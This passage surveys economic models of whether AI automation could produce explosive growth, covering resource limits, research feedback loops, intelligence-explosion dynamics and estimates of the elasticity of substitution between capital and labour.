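Machines can't manufacture more land, and a common objection is that natural resources would stop the growth. Trammell and Korinek test this by adding a fixed resource to a Cobb-Douglas function. Let m be the combined share of income going to inputs that people can accumulate by saving. In the long run those inputs grow as fast as output, so m takes the place of α in the growth formula from the Solow model:

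growth of Y = growth of A / (1 − m)

Today only capital accumulates in this way, so m is about 33%. Full automation would add labour's share to m, leaving out only natural resources, which receive less than 5% of income. If A grows 1% a year, raising m from 33% to 95% raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. This result depends heavily on the resource share. If resources received 20% of income, m would be 80% and growth would be only 5%.

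This formula gives the economy's long-run growth rate, which could take a very long time to reach. Suppose m is 95%, depreciation is 5%, people save a constant fraction of output, and capital is growing 3% a year when automation is completed. Capital growth then takes about 93 years to reach 10%. If machines are cheap enough for growth to start at 15%, the economy is close to its long-run rate from the beginning. The cost of machines therefore matters more than the resource share for growth this century.

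The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that machines can always make up for scarce resources. If resources and other inputs are gross complements, resources' share of income rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually depends on using resources more efficiently. The earlier infinite-automation formula gives the limit when resources start with 5% of income and their supply and efficiency never improve. Unlimited amounts of every other input would then multiply output by 20 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 3.6 if it is 0.3. A twentyfold increase would still allow more than 11 years of growth at 30% a year.

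The supply of energy and built-up land could also increase a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching either limit, which would take 17 or 18 years at 30% a year. The land figure is generous, since it would mean building over farms and forests. Resource limits would therefore probably end very fast growth after a few decades, but they are a weak reason to think it couldn't start.

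### The input that stopped growing with output

In the argument so far, technology has either stood still or improved at a given rate. The argument is stronger if output can also pay for new ideas. Because ideas are non-rival, expanding machines, workers and ideas together gives increasing returns to scale. This doesn't cause growth to accelerate today, because saving can double the number of machines but not the number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that labour is the only major input to growth that investment cannot increase.

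They work out how strong returns must be for growth to accelerate if AI makes labour an input that investment can increase. In Jones's model of research, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research input. Suppose research input grows with the stock of machines, and 1% more of all accumulable inputs raises output by x% with technology held fixed. Including the resulting improvement in technology, output then rises by x + λ/β percent. If this is more than 1%, each round of investment produces a bigger proportional gain than the last, and growth accelerates. Estimates for the whole US economy put λ/β at about 0.32, so x must exceed 0.68. Constant returns would make x equal to 1, and a 5% resource share would reduce it only to 0.95.

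In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that this loop has operated before. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In the data Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the link from output to population. Growth in the leading economies then settled at about 2% a year per person. Davidson argues that if AI systems could do the work of people, higher output would again produce more workers, and growth should start accelerating again.

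Davidson also reports a curve that David Roodman fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, which reaches infinity by 2047 if extended. Davidson treats this as a reason not to assume that growth will stay at its present rate, and concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the report, accepted that growth had accelerated but not that this made 30% growth plausible. He argued that the data before the nineteenth century are poor, and that growth may have been close to zero until it jumped. This makes the tenfold rise from 0.3% to 3% an unreliable precedent for another tenfold rise, because the multiple depends entirely on the early figure and is infinite if that figure was zero. In his view, history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could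 have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3% growth.

Jones is right about the multiple, and the case for 30% growth shouldn't rest on extrapolating from past growth. The history is more useful as evidence for the mechanism. A theory in which more people produce more ideas can explain both why growth accelerated for so long and why the acceleration stopped when birth rates fell. However, a sudden change in institutions around the Industrial Revolution could explain much of the same history.

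Another of Jones's objections applies to the AK model, which assumes that doubling the number of machines doubles the value of what they produce. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them wouldn't make a journey faster and might cause traffic jams. A large rise in living standards would need a new way to travel. Davidson answered that many people could first consume what the rich already do. Raising average world income from $10,000 to $1 million a year would multiply it a hundredfold without requiring any new products. Jones replied that poor countries usually stay poor because of bad government, corruption or conflict, which AI may not fix. He found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

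### The knife-edge objection

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises both reports more broadly. In an AK model, the exponent on accumulable inputs must be exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to the rate of technological progress, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper argues that explosive growth is a trivial result of choosing this "knife edge" assumption, and adds that new ideas are getting harder to find.

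The best reply is that the knife edge matters for the infinite future, while the forecasts concern decades. If the exponent is 0.95, technology never improves, depreciation is 5% a year and the economy is growing at 15%, diminishing returns take 89 years to halve that growth rate. With an exponent of 0.8, they take 22 years. Erdil and Besiroglu had also already allowed for ideas getting harder to find, since their threshold of 0.68 comes from the same research on falling research productivity that the critique cites. The critique's answer is that the returns to research would fall further as AI researchers multiplied. That is possible, but the growth in the table above needs no new ideas.

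Another objection in the critique is that a pizzeria with increasing returns will eventually run out of people who want more pizza. This would limit a machine that can only make pizza, but AI workers that can do any job could switch to whatever people want next. The objection therefore depends on whether AI would be general enough to do that.

Its stronger point is that people are the final consumers and may want other people to provide some services. Cafés still employ baristas although machines can pour coffee. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an extreme case in which people insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one-third. They find that unlimited machine output in the other tasks would still multiply GDP by eight, equivalent to about eight years of growth at 30%, if everyone whose job disappeared moved into the remaining human work.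 If nobody moved, output would only double. A strong preference for human service could therefore prevent a long period of explosive growth, but output would still rise substantially.

The Foundation for American Innovation itself expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only temporarily. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth above 30% this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the economy would grow during the temporary speed-up and how long the speed-up would last.

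### GATE: a simulation of the whole process

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines most of these elements in one simulation. Epoch AI credits Ege Erdil with starting the project, so the simulation develops the argument above more than it tests it independently.

The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), describes three connected parts:

- Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and algorithms. Together these determine how much computation is available for AI.
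- Larger training runs allow AI to perform more tasks. The remaining computation runs digital workers in those tasks.
- People, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

In the report's notation, production is

Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

where T combines all labour tasks, F is a fixed natural resource and μ its exponent. The tasks enter T through a CES function with σ below 1, so weak links can hold output back. The default settings are α = 0.35, μ = 0 and σ = 0.61. An imaginary planner chooses investment to give people the best possible consumption over time. As AI takes over the last tasks, labour becomes something investment can increase, and the economy approaches the AK model.

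Epoch AI reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) simulated automation in *AI and explosive growth redux* and found that growth could pass 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it could do 50–70%. They then made the simulation more pessimistic by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI could ever do, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation.

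The formula for effective labour in the previous section shows why partial automation can have such a large effect. If σ is 0.61 and machines do the automated tasks in abundance, going from 10% to 30% of tasks automated raises effective labour by 89%. If that happens within a few years, growth in those years is very high. With σ at 0.3, the increase is 43%. Epoch AI's default σ is probably too high, which understates bottlenecks, because it is based on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour (ε), and ε is larger than σ in a task-based model. However, Potlogea and Ho say that much lower values usually still produce a large acceleration.

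The timing depends on how much computation full automation requires. By default, the simulation assumes a training run of 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better algorithms. The largest run when the simulation starts in 2025 is about 5 × 10^25. The assumed requirement is based on comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution, and the paper allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. The simulation also assumes that enough computation will eventually automate every task, and that software can replace people in physical work without robots. By default, it includes no limit from natural resources.

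The planner also finds it best to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, over 100 times the roughly $200 billion that the paper estimates major AI firms spent in 2024. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though they say they can't fully explain the gap. The gap is also a reason to distrust the simulated dates, because automation happens so soon as a result of this spending. Potlogea and Ho call the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advises users to rely on the general pattern more than on the numbers.

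One simplification works in the opposite direction. *GATE* keeps A constant, so AI can improve chips and algorithms but cannot speed up research in medicine, energy or anything else. The paper's reason is practical. If AI could raise A, output would become infinite in finite time for many parameter values, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve.

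## The case that automating research would make growth explosive

Several economists have studied the infinite output that Epoch AI kept out of *GATE*. In their models, AI does research, some of that research improves AI, and the better AI does more research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". However, a system can keep improving itself for ever without such an explosion.

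### When self-improvement speeds up

The simplest version is a single equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, meaning how much digital labour it gets out of a given set of chips. Better software does more research, but the easy improvements run out, and β here is the balance between the two. It is positive if ideas get harder to find faster than better software can compensate, zero if the two effects cancel, and negative if the extra research wins. Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes a year, the three cases look like this:

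| β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | Growth stays constant |
| −0.5 | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |

The software in the first row never stops improving itself, yet the growth rate of S keeps falling, even though S has no upper limit. A negative β doesn't guarantee a fast explosion. If β is −0.05 and S starts out growing 2% a year, S becomes infinite only after 1,000 years. If S starts out growing 100% a year, it takes 20 years.

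Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use the same test, that each doubling must take less time than the last. The human population passed it for most of history. By their figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They then consider three ways AI could improve AI. They put the probability that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% if AI improved only software, 65% if it improved only chip designs, 80% if AI and robots only built more chips, and about 90% if all three happened at once. These are rough judgements that ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The three also tend to succeed or fail together, because all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be little help in research.

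In Jones's model of research, β measured diminishing returns for a given research effort. Write β_S for that quantity in software. If software does all its own research on a fixed set of chips, research effort is proportional to S, and

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β_S) = S^(1−(β_S−1))

The β in the simple equation is therefore β_S − 1. Software alone grows explosively if β_S is below 1, at a constant rate if β_S is exactly 1, and at a slowing rate if β_S is above 1.

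### What a singularity requires

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

An AK economy with steadily improving technology has a Type I explosion. Automating research can produce a Type II explosion. If machines do all the research and people still make all the goods, better ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more research machines, and those machines produce more ideas. This feedback leads to a singularity if β_A, the strength of diminishing returns in general research, is below 1.

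A singularity can also happen when machines do only part of the work. Suppose production and research both follow Cobb-Douglas functions in which capital does a fraction α of the tasks in making goods and f_A of the tasks in research. In the notation used here, the condition is

f_A / ((1−α) β_A) > 1

Economists' usual estimate of β_A is about 3.1. At that value, if the same fraction of tasks is automated in goods production and research, output becomes infinite once that fraction exceeds 76%.

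This result is correct, but its original proof contained a mistake. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced a simpler one. The result depends on elasticities of 1. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, machines have to do every task before output can become infinite.

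### Feedback through software, hardware and output

Treating all technology as a single stock of ideas hides large differences between fields. Computer chips, which AI runs on, have improved far faster than most technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives software, hardware and the rest of technology separate research sectors, each with its own rate of diminishing returns.

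The sectors reinforce one another through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software supplies more digital researchers, who can improve both hardware and software, and better hardware runs more of them. In the economic loop, automation and better technology raise output, and part of the extra output buys more machines.

To see how the loops combine, write digital labour as

D = S × H × K

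where H is the computation that a unit of capital provides and K is the amount of capital. Let f_S, f_H and f_A be the fractions of tasks that AI performs in software, hardware and general research, and f_Y the fraction in producing final output. Now suppose D rises by 1%. The eventual effects are:

- Research input in software rises by f_S percent, which raises S by f_S/β_S percent.
- Research input in hardware rises by f_H percent, which raises H by f_H/β_H percent.
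- General technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. As in the Solow model, the extra output also pays for more capital, so output rises by f_A/((1−α)β_A) percent.
- AI workers in production raise output by a further f_Y percent, again after capital has adjusted.

Since K grows in line with output, all four effects feed back into D. Growth is explosive if together they add up to more than the original 1%:

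f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The sum plays the same role as Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model. Its last term is the condition from the previous section, so the sum reduces to that condition when AI has no separate effect on software, hardware or production.

Davidson and colleagues take β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1 from past progress in each field, and a labour share (1−α) of about 0.6. A β_H of 0.2 means that 1% more hardware research eventually improves hardware by 5%, while the same increase in general research improves general technology by only about a third of a percent. The thresholds follow directly:

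| Where AI does a fraction f of the tasks | Sum of the terms | Growth is explosive if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54 × f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | Exactly on the edge at 100% |
| Production only | 1 × f | Exactly on the edge at 100% |
| General research only | 0.54 × f | Never |

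Hardware accounts for most of the difference between the 13% threshold and the much higher figures in earlier work. Without the software and hardware terms, AI would have to do 65% of tasks in both production and general research. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%.

The software row shows how sensitive the outcome is near the threshold for explosive growth. With β_S at 1 and AI doing all the work, the growth rate of software is proportional to the amount of computation. If computation stays constant, software grows at a constant rate. If computation grows at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to better software, software has a Type I explosion. If better software also makes computation grow faster, even slightly, the explosion becomes Type II.

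### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, with starting conditions set to match recent trends in AI progress. The model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this level of automation, so the six years are not a forecast of when AI companies will achieve that level.

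Putting those fractions into the condition gives a sum of 1.33, of which software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03. The small amount of automation outside software is therefore decisive. If β_S is 1.5 instead of 1, software contributes only 0.67, the sum falls to 0.99, and growth no longer explodes. Plausible estimates of β_S lie on both sides of 1.5, so the simulation is stronger evidence that a singularity is possible in such a model than that automating software research would lead to one.

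The condition also doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. Automation of 14% everywhere is just above the threshold, and acceleration from there could take a very long time. The six-year result requires both a sum well above 1 and the simulation's fast initial growth in software and computing.

### What bottlenecks change

The baseline model has elasticities of substitution of 1 throughout, so it is a Cobb-Douglas model in which automation changes the exponents, as in Zeira's model. It exaggerates the gains from partial automation in the same way. Suppose AI does 20% of hardware research and the supply of digital labour rises a thousandfold. In the baseline, research input rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about four. If σ is 0.5 and the number of people doing the other 80% stays the same, research input can rise by at most 25%, however many digital workers there are.

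The history of automation in research gives some reason to doubt thresholds as low as 13%. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* lists research tasks that machines have already taken over or sped up, including typing, data analysis, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. Computers have become vastly better and cheaper at several of these tasks, yet growth has not exploded. One explanation is that the tasks were a very small part of research. Another is that σ is below 1, so even with cheap computation, research was limited by the tasks people still had to do.

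Davidson and colleagues extend the model to allow for bottlenecks. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The earlier formula for effective labour gives an idea of how fast that is. Suppose that each time digital labour doubles, AI becomes able to do another 10% of the tasks that people still perform. With σ at 0.5, effective research labour then rises by (1/0.9)^2, or 23%, per doubling. A Cobb-Douglas function with f fixed at 30% would give the same increase, because 2^0.30 is also 1.23. Continuing automation can therefore replace the fixed exponent, and the thresholds above become minimum speeds. The next table gives the share of the remaining human tasks that AI has to take over with each doubling of digital labour:

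| Where automation advances | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Software and hardware research | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Hardware research only | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Software research only (on the edge) | 29% | 38% |

These speeds are demanding mainly because they apply to each doubling of digital labour, however long it takes. Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year. If digital labour doubled every year, automation across the economy would have to advance at more than twice that pace if σ is 0.5, and at three times that pace if σ is 0.3. As growth accelerates, the doublings come sooner, so automation has to keep accelerating too. When a doubling takes a month, AI has to take over 4.5% of the remaining tasks every month, even with σ at 0.5.

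Automation at a constant yearly pace is not enough. In that case, by the formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a fixed number of researchers produces technology growth of

growth of technology = x / ((1−σ) β)

where x is the share of remaining research tasks that machines take over each year. If x is 20%, σ is 0.5 and β_S is 1, software settles at growth of 40% a year. That is fast but steady.

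Automation also has to continue until people have almost nothing essential left to do. If some research task, such as running physical experiments, always needed a person, the acceleration would end. The argument for explosive growth therefore depends on AI getting better at new kinds of task as it becomes more abundant. More copies of a system that can do only the current tasks would not be enough.

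### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if better software immediately helped to produce the next improvement. In practice, someone has to design, train and test each new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such round the generation time, and argues that a singularity is possible only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the earlier example with β at −0.5, the twentieth doubling takes 12 hours. If every round takes at least a few weeks, software cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

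Growth could still be enormous with a minimum generation time. Suppose each round takes six months, and the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After six years, capability would be about 3 × 10^23 times its starting level, and the growth rate would still be rising. A minimum generation time rules out a literal singularity, but not explosive growth in the looser sense. It matters more for hardware, where a better design helps only after factories have produced the new chips. Hardware supplies most of the margin above 1 in the six-year simulation, so long delays there could substantially change the date.

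Assuming the power S^(1−β) is restrictive because it allows nothing between a constant growth rate and a singularity. If dS/dt is S log S instead, the growth rate rises for ever but S stays finite at all times. This could happen if S counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* acknowledges that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that diminishing returns could easily push the system out of that range. This objection is therefore weaker than the one based on generation time.

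The same article also gives a reason these models could be too cautious. They usually measure software by its efficiency, so progress means more digital workers on the same chips rather than smarter ones. AI would presumably work on making itself more intelligent as well as more efficient.

### Why another model finds almost no effect

An intelligence explosion might not raise output much by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* considers AI that becomes infinitely good at cognitive tasks while physical tasks remain essential. Output then explodes only if the AI can also discover ways to make physical work vastly more productive.

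Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume much weaker links between AI, research and output. Anton Korinek is also a co-author of the paper with the six-year singularity. The newer model, an Anthropic Institute working paper, covers the years to 2030 and has three scenarios, with very little effect through research in any of them:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
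|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |
| Growth of ideas, a year (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |

Research in this model is a fixed share of GDP spent on researchers, equipment and computation. AI doesn't change that share, so it raises research input only in proportion to GDP. In the model, AI can do only cognitive tasks and σ is 0.5, so physical work limits GDP and therefore research input. Even in the extreme scenario, research input in 2030 is only about a third higher than without AI.

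The extra research then has little time to take effect. An increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but most of the gain takes decades, and the model stops in 2030. The extra research raises labour productivity by less than 1% in every scenario.

Korinek and colleagues say that their model leaves out important feedback between research and automation, cannot produce the explosive growth of the other paper, and probably gives a lower bound for the effect of research. Several assumptions separate the two:

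- **What research improves.** In the explosive model, research produces better software and hardware, which supply more digital labour. In the Anthropic Institute model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI. The authors set AI's future abilities directly in each scenario, so any gains from AI improving itself are already part of those assumptions.
- **How hard ideas are to find.** Both papers use the estimate of 3.1 for general research. The explosive model adds software and hardware sectors with much weaker diminishing returns, while the Anthropic Institute model has only one stock of ideas.
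- **What holds research back.** The baseline of the explosive model lets abundant AI labour make up for scarce human labour. The Anthropic Institute model doesn't, and it rules out rapid progress in robotics before 2030.

The physical bottleneck explains why research input rises so little by 2030, but removing it would not make growth explosive in the Anthropic Institute model. In that model, 1% more output funds 1% more research, which eventually adds about 0.35% to the stock of ideas and at most about the same percentage to output. The equivalent figure in the six-year simulation is 1.33%. At 0.35%, each round of gains is about a third the size of the one before, so an initial 1% rise in output eventually levels off at about 1.5%. To get explosive growth, Korinek and colleagues would have to assume that research improves AI itself or that ideas are much easier to find.

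## How easily capital replaces labour

The models in the previous sections use very different values for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti, 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute model, 0.61 in *GATE* and 1 in the baseline model behind the six-year singularity. Most of the evidence concerns ε, the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole, and economists infer σ from ε.

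### Why the elasticity is hard to measure

ε would be easy to measure if wages rose and nothing else changed, but technology changes at the same time. Let A_L be the productivity of labour and A_K the productivity of capital in a CES function. Then

growth of K/L = ε × growth of w/r + (1−ε) × growth of A_L/A_K

Nobody observes A_L or A_K, so the equation has two unknowns. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, gives figures for the American private sector from 1987 to 2021. Capital per worker grew 1.7% a year, wages grew 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital, and TFP grew 0.58%. Every row of this table fits those figures:

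| ε | Growth of labour's productivity | Growth of capital's productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% a year | −0.6% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | −0.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | −1.5% |
| 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1.9 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their prices can never determine ε on their own, so every estimate needs an extra assumption. Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and materials are unrelated to one another, and calls this assumption heroic. Young then finds the elasticities that best reproduce how inputs and TFP moved together in 61 industries, and gets an ε of about one half. Jones and Tonetti cite an earlier draft's estimate of 0.4–0.5.

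An ε of one half implies that capital became less productive every year, which seems odd for a period when computers were improving rapidly. Task-based models can explain this. As machines take over more tasks, firms spread their capital across them, leaving less for each. If σ is below 1, this looks like falling capital productivity in the data, even when every machine has improved.

### Thousands of estimates, and a correction

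In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of ε from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 if each study counts equally, which would make Cobb-Douglas a decent approximation, but they argue that this average is badly inflated.

One reason is publication bias. A study with noisy data can easily produce a negative elasticity, and its author, knowing that this makes no sense, will look for a better specification. The same noise can produce an elasticity that is far too high, but nothing about a value of 1.5 tells the author to discard it. Noisy studies therefore report high numbers on average. Gechert and colleagues fitted a line through the data:

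reported estimate = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error

The corrected average, which is the estimate expected from a study with a standard error of zero, is about 0.5. Four other, more complex corrections gave values between 0.43 and 0.55.

They got from 0.5 to their preferred figure of 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6, by giving more weight to the methods they trust. Two of their preferences are enough to produce this drop. They favour comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and studies that include how firms' demand for capital responds to its cost over studies that look only at labour and wages. Both preferences are defensible, but they admit that best practice is subjective. Young cites another survey, by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which covers 2,419 American estimates and concludes that plausible values lie between 0.45 and 0.87. The correction for publication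 bias is more convincing than the further reduction to 0.3.

### From factories to the whole economy

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) avoids the problem of changing technology by comparing American factories in the same year. Wage differences between local areas last for decades, while machines cost roughly the same everywhere. The paper uses census data on more than 180,000 manufacturing plants a year to measure how the ratio of spending on capital to spending on labour varies with the local wage. If ε is 0.4, that ratio should be about 6% lower where wages are 10% higher, because plants don't replace enough labour to offset the higher wages.

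"Micro Data and Macro Technology" finds an ε between 0.3 and 0.5 for individual plants. Wages might be high in some places because local workers suit a particular technology, so the paper also estimates ε using only wage differences that come from climate or from growth in other local industries. The results barely change. The paper doesn't fit a production function to output, so the accounting identity described earlier doesn't undermine its result in the way it undermines many others.

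A whole industry can substitute more easily than its plants do, because customers move to capital-intensive plants when wages rise. Oberfield and Raval write this as

ε of industry = (1−χ) × ε of plant + χ × e

where χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is how strongly business shifts between plants when their costs change. In 1987 the averages were about 0.1 for χ, 0.43 for ε within plants and 2.9 for e, which gives an industry elasticity of 0.68. Houthakker had shown that rigid firms can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy, but real plants are too similar for this to bring ε up to 1.

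For manufacturing as a whole, they estimate that ε is between 0.5 and 0.7. This assumes the available technologies stay fixed. If expensive labour also leads inventors to design different machines, the long-run value is between their estimate and 1, which matters for forecasts that run for decades.

### Estimates above 1

The best-known contrary estimate is 1.25, which Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman published in 2014. They compared countries where the price of capital had changed by different amounts. They wanted to explain why labour's share of income had fallen around the world, and their explanation, cheaper investment goods, works only if ε is above 1. If capital became 25% cheaper relative to wages, a labour share of 65% would fall to 63.3% with an ε of 1.25. With an ε of 0.5, it would rise to 68.2%, because firms would save more from the lower price of capital than they would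 spend on extra machines.

Gechert and colleagues cite Glover and Short, who found biases in the 1.25 estimate. Gechert and colleagues' own analysis suggests that comparisons between countries tend to give high values, and only 21% of the estimates they collected exceed 1. The evidence is therefore against 1.25 as an average for all capital.

But an average can hide large differences between kinds of capital. In *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, Jerbashian (2024) separated information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital, using data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020. Traditional capital was a gross complement to labour, but information technology and intellectual property together were a gross substitute.

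In the Cleveland Fed working paper *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) treat AI as a separate kind of capital in the American economy. They estimate an elasticity of 0.89 between AI and a bundle of graduate labour and other equipment, compared with 0.24 between graduates and that equipment. They find little evidence that AI broadly replaces skilled workers. However, spending on AI hardware has too short a history for their method, so they used computers and peripherals instead. The 0.89 therefore mostly reflects how firms use computers, and it is already much closer to 1 than the estimates for capital in general.

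### Getting from ε to σ

As explained earlier, ε is larger than σ, because higher wages also lead firms to hand some tasks to machines.

For example, suppose σ is 0.3, capital receives 35% of income, and wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital. If capital and labour keep doing the same tasks, capital per worker rises 2.9%. If firms also automate tasks worth 0.5% of total costs, they use 1.4% more capital and 0.8% less labour, which brings the total rise in capital per worker to about 5%. An economist who measured the result would find an ε of about 0.5, even though σ is only 0.3 and firms automated only a few tasks.

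Jones and Tonetti use this reasoning to argue that estimates of ε set an upper bound on σ. They cite the estimates from Gechert and colleagues, Oberfield and Raval, and Young, and choose 0.3 for σ. The bound is a good argument against values near 1, but it doesn't show that σ is 0.3. If ε is between 0.5 and 0.7, σ could be 0.3 or 0.5, depending on how many tasks move between labour and capital. If ε is 0.3, as Gechert and colleagues prefer, σ must be lower than 0.3.

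Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute model, a value that traces back to Anders Humlum's 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They also mention estimates above 1 from studies of occupations, such as one by Burstein, Morales and Vogel. How broadly researchers define the categories may explain part of the difference. Oberfield and Raval's demand estimates show that goods in narrower categories replace each other more easily. The elasticity is about 1 between industries but 3 to 7 between plants in the same industry, since one factory's chairs replace another's more easily than furniture replaces food.

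The right σ therefore depends on the question. A low value suits a forecast in which AI does all cognitive work and people do all physical work, because these are very broad categories. A higher value suits a forecast about automating a single occupation whose work overlaps with that of others. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 even between contract reviews by AI and by people, which is hard to defend if the reviews are equally good. The low value also makes their estimate of AI's gains more cautious.

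In the infinite-automation formula, the gain from free cognitive work is 19% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5.

### What shares of income add

Labour's share of income in the United States fell from about 70% in 1970 to 62% in 2011. In manufacturing it fell from 73% to 55%, and more than half of that drop came after 2000. Capital per worker was rising at the same time. This combination does not prove that ε is above 1, because automation can lower the labour share even when ε is below 1.

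Oberfield and Raval used their own estimate of ε to separate the two explanations in manufacturing. Technological change, defined broadly to include offshoring, lowered the labour share by about 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. The rising cost of labour relative to capital offset only a little of this, and its effect hardly changed over time, so it can't explain the sharp fall after 2000. The fall in the labour share is therefore weak evidence about ε, though it is good evidence that something replaced workers in American factories.

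Computing gives a cleaner test because its price has fallen so far. Its share of business income rose from about 3.7% in the late 1990s to 4.3%, then fell to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as a sign of an elasticity below 1.

However, this fall is small for such a large change in price. When a small input gets cheaper, its share of income changes in proportion to its price raised to the power of 1 minus the elasticity. Luduvice and Pinheiro show that the quality-adjusted price of information technology fell 77% between 1990 and 2001, or about 12.5% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate for another 23 years, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut computing's share from 4.3% to about 0.5%. The actual share of 3.0% implies an elasticity of almost 0.9, or a little under 0.8 if prices fell only half as fast.

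This rough figure includes the new uses people found for computers, so the underlying σ could still be 0.3. But it means that new uses made up for most of the value the old ones lost. If AI follows the same pattern, a ceiling calculated with its uses held fixed will underestimate its effect.

### Whether the estimates apply to AI

Economists often use past estimates to rule out scenarios for AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses them to object to the robot model, and it also treats the case in which AI lowers wages as implausible.

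ε depends on which machines exist, which weakens this inference. In the earlier example, a 10% rise in relative wages led firms to automate tasks worth only 0.5% of costs, because machines were close to competitive in only a few more jobs. Suppose AI became almost competitive with people across much of office work, so that the same rise led firms to automate tasks worth 10% of costs. Capital per worker would then rise by more than 50%, and ε would be nearly 5, although σ would still be 0.3.

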